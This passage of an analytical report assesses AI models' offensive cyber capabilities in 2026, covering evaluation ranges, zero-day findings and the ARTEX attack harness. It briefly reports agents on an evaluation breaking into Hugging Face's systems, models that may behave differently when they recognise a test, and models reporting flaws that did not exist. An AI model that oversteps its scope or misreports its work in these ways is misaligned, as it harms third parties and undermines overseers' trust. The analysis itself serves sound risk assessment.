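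AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the newer one completed The Last Ones twice as often. If the two had the same size and architecture, as checkpoints usually do, further training must have produced the improvement. A new architecture is then less likely to explain the whole jump, though the comparison doesn't show what the further training contained.

### Whether other skills improved as much

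One way to test Anthropic's explanation is to look at Mythos Preview's performance outside security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks", so the improvement extended beyond attacks.

Anthropic also keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index of general ability. Its leading models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on that index, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend, which puts it roughly five months ahead. Epoch AI estimated a seven-month lead in security, with a margin of error that easily includes five, so the model's general improvement could account for most or all of its improvement in security. The comparison is rough because the two indexes use different tests and one follows only Anthropic's models.

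The gains were largest in security, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other fields. This unevenness is only weak evidence for either side. Sceptics emphasise that one would expect it if Anthropic had trained the model on security tasks. But one would also expect it from a small improvement at each step, which can multiply the number of working exploits because they take many steps, while hardly changing the score on a test of short questions.

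Results on longer operations add a little support for general training. Epoch AI collected scores on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests whether models can plan and complete whole operations:

| Model | Developer | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |

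Training on isolated exploits would not obviously teach a model to choose between plans or recover from its own mistakes, but general training on long software projects might. Anthropic could also have trained the model on simulated networks, so the scores may reflect direct training. They show progress on an ability that critics of the scaling view had said models lacked, but the best model still failed on almost two-thirds of its runs.

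### Attempts to add or remove the skill

After announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to make a model less skilled at cyberattacks. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 then scored 20 points below Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks. Anthropic said its successor, Opus 4.8, remained "substantially behind Mythos Preview on cyber capabilities".

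Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview in general, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of removing security training. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview, so it would probably have been a worse attacker even if Anthropic had done nothing to hold it back. A more useful test would compare two versions of Opus 4.7, one trained normally and one with its attack skill reduced. If Anthropic could remove much of the attack skill while leaving programming skill intact, the two skills would be less closely connected than its explanation of Mythos Preview suggests.

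By contrast, researchers in other published experiments trained small models directly on security tasks and measured the gain. The two experiments described earlier, on Linux privilege escalation and on planning in *Mastermind*, give an idea of what direct training can do.

The privilege-escalation experiment supports the sceptics less than it seems to. Cheap training raised a small model's success rate from 40.8% to 93.3%, but 38.4 of the 52.5 points gained came from imitating a stronger model. Anthropic could not have taught Mythos Preview to surpass every existing model mainly by having it copy a better one, so the 14.1 points added by reinforcement learning are the more relevant figure for a frontier model. In *Mastermind*, training the planner added 7.5 points.

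Percentage points slightly understate the gains from that last stage of training, because both systems were already doing well before it. Reinforcement learning cut the privilege-escalation model's failure rate from 20.8% to 6.7%, removing about two-thirds of its remaining failures. A similar reduction at each step of a long exploit could greatly increase the success rate for the whole exploit.

The trained model's trouble with an unfamiliar type of weakness is evidence against direct training as the explanation. If Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on a narrow set of attacks, the model should have done much worse on targets unlike those in its exercises. Instead, Cheng and colleagues report improvement on all three kinds of target in ExploitGym: a browser component, the core of the Linux operating system, and ordinary programs. Mythos Preview was also the only model they tested that broke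 all 12 in a set of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The real attacks on those contracts became public after the models' training data ended. Direct training could still explain these results, but only if the exercises were varied enough to teach general skills, in which case the two explanations would be largely the same.

The evidence suggests that a mixture of general and security training produced the jump, with general training probably contributing more. It gives little reason to believe that a secret technique was involved.

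### Was reasoning-model training itself a breakthrough?

All of these explanations assume the methods of 2026. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the OpenAI models of 2025 all depend on the reasoning training used in the models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024. The claim that the methods of 2022 were enough is true only if that training was helpful but not necessary.

The argument that the new training was a breakthrough starts with how little models could do without it. According to AISI, no model could complete any of its expert-level security tasks before April 2025. On The Last Ones, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from before the reasoning models, got stuck long before it had used 10 million tokens, so giving such a model more time was no substitute for the new training.

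The components were public in 2022, but that also doesn't settle whether a breakthrough was needed. Researchers could have combined them in many ways, and nobody had shown which combination would work. DeepSeek tried an AlphaZero-style search and abandoned it. Discovering that a simpler method succeeds at large scale is a research result, even if each part of the method is old. On this argument, someone who said in 2022 that no breakthrough was needed was relying on a discovery nobody had made yet.

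The opposing argument is that reasoning training let models succeed in fewer attempts at tasks they could already do occasionally. Reinforcement learning can reward only behaviour that sometimes succeeds. If a model without this training sometimes finds the right solution, and a program can recognise it, an attacker can run the model more times instead of training it.

Running an older model many times could be affordable. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000, or under $20 a run. If an older model succeeded once in 1,000 attempts at the same price, and reasoning training raised this to one in three, the average cost of a success would fall from $20,000 to $60. But many companies, states and criminal groups could pay $20,000, so the training wouldn't count as a breakthrough under the definition used here.

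General progress would probably have continued without reasoning training. Doubling every 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 16-fold from September 2024 to April 2026. At the long-term rate of one doubling every 9.8 months, the same growth would take about 40 months instead of 19. By this estimate, reasoning training brought the abilities of early 2026 forward by less than two years. This probably understates its effect, because the long-term rate includes recent reasoning models and older methods might have stopped improving altogether.

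Whether repeated attempts could have replaced reasoning training depends on the kind of attack. For finding flaws and writing exploits, they might well have, if the older model had some chance of success. An agent doing this work can use a private copy of the software and fail as often as its owner can afford.

Repeated attempts are a much poorer substitute inside a watched network. If each failure carries a 20% risk of expulsion, an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.5% chance of succeeding before the defenders remove it, while one that succeeds once in three has a 71% chance. Extra computing during the attack cannot close that gap, so reasoning training comes much closer to being a breakthrough for attacks against active defenders, and perhaps for long attacks in general.

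### What would settle the matter

Anthropic could resolve much of the dispute over Mythos Preview by disclosing a few facts about its training. The most useful would be the share of its reinforcement-learning tasks that involved finding or exploiting flaws, including capture-the-flag tasks. It could also publish the model's attack and programming scores at regular points during training. If the two rose together from the start, that would support general training as the explanation. If attack skill rose sharply soon after security tasks were added, the sceptics would probably be right. An outside auditor could check these records without making the training method public.

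An ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures the effect, would give a clearer answer. Anthropic could repeat the later training on the same pretrained model, using the same amount of compute but replacing every security task with ordinary programming tasks. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws in ExploitGym. If the retrained copy still exploited around 140, that would show that security training had contributed little, while a result near the 15 that Opus 4.6 exploited would show that it had been essential.

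To test for an undisclosed technique, Anthropic could run a different experiment, training a model with the Opus 4.6 method but with the scale, data and exercises used for Mythos Preview. If the resulting model came close to Mythos Preview, no new technique was needed. If it fell far short, that would suggest the method had changed in some important way, though other companies might already have made the same change.

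These experiments would be expensive at full scale, but outside researchers could run smaller versions on open-weight models. They would train one copy of a model on security tasks and another on an equal amount of ordinary programming, then test both on kinds of flaw that were in neither copy's training tasks. A small model might benefit more from direct training than a large one that already has extensive security knowledge, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several model sizes.

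To test whether reasoning training was a breakthrough, developers would need to compare the same modern model before and after it. They could give the earlier version the best available harness and thousands of attempts at each exploit. If it eventually solved most of the tasks that the finished model solves, reasoning training mainly lowered the cost of solving them. If it never solved many of them, the case for a breakthrough would be much stronger. Developers would also have to use a model pretrained only on text from before the first reasoning models, because later text includes those models' output and could teach a new model to imitate them.

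In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. If another developer releases such a model with a full account of its training, and that account contains only previously published methods, it will show that reaching that level doesn't require a secret technique.

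## Whether success in simulations carries over to hardened and real targets

Designers of practice networks usually make sure an attacker can get through. AISI's practice networks from early 2026 were small and undefended, and the AI agent started with access to the network. They are now nearly too easy to test the leading models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 come close to completing one of them, The Last Ones.

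A company's real network may be harder to attack than one built for an exercise, because its owners update it and pay people to monitor it, or easier, because many of its systems have gone years without maintenance. Tests and incidents from late 2026 give some evidence on both possibilities.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) that two models had solved it.

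The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and NCSC helped review its security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes three separate systems of accounts and permissions, one each for general business, IT management and research. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software monitors the computers for malicious activity.

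The agent starts on a machine with attack tools and a connection to the network, but no login. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers, which it proves by recovering an encoded copy of an administrator's password. AISI told the models only this objective.

The most important difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route to the goal in Zero Energy. Without a planted route, the testers couldn't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol had failed because it missed something or because the network was secure. The newer models later showed that the network was not secure.

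| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short another run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 50 million would have missed at least half of its successes.

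According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

This is the closest public evidence for the whole-attack condition in OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires a model to attack hardened targets with novel strategies, given only a broad goal. It also counts against the claim that agents can't learn during an operation, although only a comparison with runs in which the models' notes are erased would settle that. Still, a new technique for getting past one company's defences is a much smaller advance than a new class of attack, and 15 hours is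 much shorter than the weeks some real operations take.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so it is very likely reliable on this network. The standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 74% to 100%. But all the runs had the same target, so they sample only one network. If AISI had picked one company's network at random and the model had beaten it, the same calculation would give an interval of 2.5% to 100% for the share of such networks it can beat. AISI designed its network instead of picking one at random, so even that wide range has no firm basis.

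### What the network lacked

The most serious flaw in the test was a fault in the range's router that let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the company. AISI had intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the fault let them reach protected internal services without doing so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this starting point as "a position of assumed compromise", though the models still had no login credentials.

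The result therefore shows little about whether the models could have broken in from outside. An agent that gets into such a network 10% of the time and always takes it over afterwards succeeds only 10% of the time overall. The comparison with The Last Ones is less affected, because AISI deliberately gave models access to that network too. AISI plans to isolate the next version of Zero Energy better and to test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

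Some defences were also missing. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that isolates login secrets from the rest of the computer, because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Attackers often use stolen login secrets to move through a network, so this may have made the models' work much easier. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, though the models couldn't look up recently published flaws because AISI ran the tests without internet access.

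Nobody responded to the attacks. The security software on the computers worked automatically, and the fictional company had no security team and no AI system to investigate alerts. A simple calculation shows why this matters for attacks that take hours. If defenders have a chance h of noticing and expelling the intruder in each hour, an attack that needs t hours finishes with probability

(1 − h)ᵗ.

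If defenders had a 5% chance of expelling the attacker each hour (h = 5%), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would escape expulsion about 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours only 11%. A skilled team might have a much higher h, and a company that ignores its alerts has an h near zero. Zero Energy does not estimate h.

The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations use cloud services for logins and security. It had no real users and no forgotten old systems. This probably made the test harder in some respects, since old systems give an attacker more openings and users can be deceived. AISI's goal was also narrow, because the agent only had to recover an administrator's password. To steal valuable research, it would also have to find the research and copy it out unnoticed.

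Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several leading models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of the institute's own cloud research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. This shows that the models' knowledge applies outside practice ranges. But staff directed the search on a system they already controlled, so the exercise is weak evidence of whether the models could break into a real target.

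OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off during the Zero Energy tests, so the results measure what the models can do, not what the public could get them to do. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. Recognising the test can't have produced a false success, because the model had to recover a real secret. But it could have affected how carefully the model behaved, since an agent that thinks its target is an exercise has little reason to avoid detection.

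Other limits of the test make the models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could each have improved the scores, so it treats the scores as a minimum.

### What the result means for the forecast

Zero Energy comes close to meeting Bar 2, because the agents worked without human help on a network with strong controls and no planted weakness. It does not fully meet Bar 2 because of the missing updates, the disabled protections and the head start. It provides no evidence about Bar 3.

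NCSC takes a similar view. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, argues in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But Infosecurity Magazine quotes him warning that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

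Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. He argues that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, given the practices the NCSC commonly sees. This inference is reasonable for companies that don't monitor their networks, but for the others, whether the models would succeed depends on how quickly the company would notice the attack. Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

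The test favours the view that better models matter more than better harnesses (the software around the models). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, its successor succeeded in every completed run, and the next model did too, taking about a third as long. AISI doesn't attribute the difference to any change in the harness.

It is less clear whether scaling produced those better models, because OpenAI hasn't published a full account of how it trained them. OpenAI has mentioned larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra, and it restarted one of those runs on August 28 after a pause. More of the same training may therefore explain part of GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement, but OpenAI hasn't said which run produced it.

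AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI expected this even though it has tested more leading models on attacks than almost anyone and had measured a doubling time of under five months. It overestimated how much harder a hardened network would be for models than a weak one, at least on this network.

### GPT-6 Astra on real software

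A simulated company runs real software, but testers choose how it is arranged. Irregular's FrontierCyber partly avoids this problem by using real systems with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, Easy | 14% | 63% |
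| Real systems, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Whole operations | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks, attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks, evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores suggest that success in simulations may not carry over to real systems. It succeeded at 94% of the short network exercises and 85% of the short exercises on flaws, but solved only 15% of the challenges on real systems and never solved Zero Energy. A forecaster who had seen only the short exercises would have greatly overestimated how well it would do on the harder tests. The forecaster would also have missed most of GPT-6 Astra's improvement, because scores on the short exercises had little room left to rise.

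The difficulty levels are rough guides. Irregular assigned them by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Only the results on Elite challenges differed clearly from the rest.

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during these tests, and Irregular describes three. One was in a widely used open-source database, and the model turned it into an exploit that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser. The third let an app on a modern, updated phone change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the organisations responsible and has left out the technical details.

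For the browser exploit, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the layer that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker facing an ordinary installation would need a second exploit to get through it. Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

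OpenAI reached a different conclusion about the same model. It reports that, in tests led by experts, Astra fully compromised a hardened browser, including its sandbox, and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

OpenAI also reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests known flaws in Chrome's V8 component. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, used far fewer tokens, and discovered two zero-days while doing so.

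The two accounts may not contradict each other. "Expert-led" could mean that people chose promising targets, allowed more time or redirected the model when it got stuck, any of which would make success more likely. The companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", and OpenAI doesn't name the browser or the operating system. OpenAI's own exploit condition requires success on "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI has publicly described only a few. OpenAI was rating its own model, and Irregular worked with OpenAI on its assessment, so neither company is a disinterested judge.

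The results suggest that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in much of the software that companies use, and sometimes in the best-defended products. That meets Bar 2 for some individual programs. The results don't show whether the model could do the same throughout a large organisation, where it would have to get past several such products in a row.

In Irregular's results, GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's success on whole operations and on real systems, but its score for avoiding detection hardly changed. According to the scaling view, general training should improve every part of an attack. Here it seems to have improved the parts with a clear test of success, but not evasion, where feedback is scarce.

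The stalled evasion score is the best evidence from 2026 for a missing ability, but it isn't strong. There are only 22 short tasks in total, so the score is based on few tasks. OpenAI may also have chosen not to train the model to evade detection, or trained it not to. The evidence would be much stronger if a developer had tried hard to raise the score with known methods and failed.

### GTG-1002

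In tests, a model's developers or their partners run the attack, whereas real attacks show what other people can do with the models they manage to obtain. A model can also attack a real organisation without anyone intending it. In July 2026, for example, agents working on an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign it named GTG-1002. According to Irregular, a skilled team of intruders connected a leading model to a custom harness. The model helped survey targets, develop exploits, plan movement between machines and handle the data. People chose the targets, checked the model's work and made the key decisions.

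The intruders had good reason to check the model's work, because it sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist or misdescribed the data it had found. An automatic checker catches such errors in training, but in this campaign the intruders did the checking themselves, which limited how much of the operation they could leave to the model.

The campaign was consistent with a weakness Irregular had seen in its own tests. Models of late 2025 were good at tactics, such as writing a correct command or suggesting what to try next on a particular service, but bad at strategy, so the length of an attack was still an effective barrier.

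GTG-1002 doesn't meet any of the three bars, because people made the important decisions. It shows that a model can be useful in a real intrusion well before it can carry one out on its own. It is also evidence for engineering over new research, since the intruders got these results by building a harness around an existing model. Irregular expected further progress to come largely from better memory, tools and control software. But when models improved from near zero to about 60% on its hardest short tasks in the second half of 2025, it attributed the gain to a mixture of reasoning, training data and harnesses.

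The strategic weakness has since shrunk. On CyScenarioBench, which Irregular designed to measure it, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 scenarios. Unless OpenAI found a new method and did not disclose it, known methods were enough to produce these successes within a year of the weaknesses seen in 2025.

### ARTEX

The harness behind GTG-1002 belonged to one skilled team, but in July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 publicly released a similar program, ARTEX, as open-source software meant for authorised security testing. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator names a target and an objective in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the objective into smaller tasks for several agents. The agents run existing security tools, read the results and choose the next step, while the operator can watch on a dashboard and intervene.

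ARTEX has no model of its own. An operator can connect it to Claude, OpenAI's models or cheaper ones such as DeepSeek's. The FBI examined installations that attackers controlled, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common. According to the FBI, this is because the models are cheap, are capable enough, and do not visibly refuse when a user describes an attack as penetration testing.

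The FBI warned on November 13 that it had found several groups using ARTEX since at least August, against targets including banks, governments, hospitals and defence companies. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI thinks ARTEX lets small groups run several campaigns at once and lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks.

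ARTEX is also noisy. Its traffic may set off alarms, but the FBI points out that defenders have little time to organise a response before the attackers reach their goal. By the earlier formula, if defenders have a 20% chance of expelling ARTEX in each hour, a three-hour attack still avoids expulsion 51% of the time, compared with 45% for a 15-hour attack with a 5% chance of expulsion per hour. A fast attacker can therefore beat slow defenders without any skill at hiding, so the flat evasion scores are less reassuring than they look.

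No reliable total of victims exists, and estimates of the damage vary because they count different things. The FBI's notice describes the theft of personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also describes an attack on a backup service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, that gave access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, though the attackers may not have used that access. The security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, including 1,608 that anyone could reach, but some of these may belong to legitimate testers. Censys, another security company, found far more activity than the reported campaigns account for, according to an Infosecurity Magazine headline.

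Check Point also got into the databases of ten carelessly configured installations and could read the attackers' instructions and what the agents did. In one operation, the attackers told ARTEX to steal certificates that let people distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store. The agents attacked ten online services that sold or distributed the certificates. They got in through basic mistakes, such as administrator passwords written into the software and interfaces that required no login, and through flaws that let them run their own code. The operator mostly left the agents alone, checking progress and occasionally changing priorities.

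The agents stole more than 300 certificates along with their passwords, but only three passed the researchers' checks. Counting stolen items can therefore make an agent look far more effective than it is.

This operation is good evidence that agents have met Bar 1 outside the laboratory. The agents even found their own way in, a step that AISI's ranges left out. Some of the other victims may have had active defenders, but the reports don't establish which systems anyone was monitoring, so these cases are poor evidence for Bar 3.

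ARTEX is also the clearest case for engineering, because its users needed only a public harness and a cheap model, not a leading model or a new training method. But nobody has published a comparison of the same models with and without ARTEX, and its success also depended on cheap models becoming good enough by the summer of 2026. The same harness with a 2023 model would probably have achieved much less.

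ARTEX's developer took the original down on October 8 because of the attacks, but by then other people had made copies and adapted versions, including a commercial one called ARTEX PRO. CERT-EU, which protects the European Union's institutions, says ARTEX doesn't technically enforce the limits an operator sets on its targets. Whether the agents stay within those limits depends on the settings and the model.

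### Skill and neglect

ARTEX and Zero Energy are evidence about two different abilities. In Zero Energy, agents found a way through a network whose designers had tried to close every route. ARTEX's users mostly broke into systems that nobody had tried very hard to secure. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against supplier portals, old services, employee tools and other systems that get less attention than a company's main products.

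An attacker who doesn't care which victim they get needs much less skill. Suppose an agent can break into only 1% of the systems it tries. It will almost certainly fail against one chosen company, but if it tries 1,000 companies, it will break into about ten. If each attempt costs $1.19, AISI's estimate for a long attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, all 1,000 cost $1,190, or about $119 for each success. That model performed poorly on The Last Ones, so a model that scores low on a simulated takeover could still do harm.

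Simulation scores can therefore be too high or too low as estimates of what a model can do to real targets. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on an easy range but was less capable against a hardened network than that score suggested. A cheap model with a low score can still do more to thousands of neglected networks than its score suggests.

One way to tell the two kinds of attack apart is whether ordinary upkeep would have stopped them. A required login or a properly stored password would have blocked several of the routes that ARTEX's agents took to the certificates. Prompt updates could not have stopped GPT-6 Astra's zero-days, because no fix existed. Haigh's advice after Zero Energy was mostly about upkeep, such as updating exposed systems within hours and disconnecting old ones that nobody can monitor, and he acknowledged that none of it was new.

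NCSC expects neglected systems to remain common. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. NCSC's earlier forecast to 2027 predicted a divide between systems that keep up with the threat from AI and a large share that are more vulnerable. It said attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of publication, and expected AI to shorten that time further. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much.

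These are mostly predictions about Bar 1, and they could all come true even if AI never learned to beat a well-defended network. Attacks on neglected systems can also increase very quickly, because they need only cheap models and a harness that people can copy.

The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The article also describes a major attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions as "AI-fuelled", and Engadget reports that the attack disabled some of the department's online services for days. Neither article explains what the AI did or how well defended the systems were. Reports could have risen because agents became more skilled, because more people used tools like ARTEX, or because victims became more likely to suspect AI and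 report it.

To assign such an attack to one of the three bars, investigators would have to record how well the victim maintained its systems, whether anyone responded during the attack, and how often a person helped the agent. Victims can provide the first two, but the evidence of human help is usually on the attacker's computers. Check Point could tell how often a person helped in the certificate thefts because the thieves had left their databases open.
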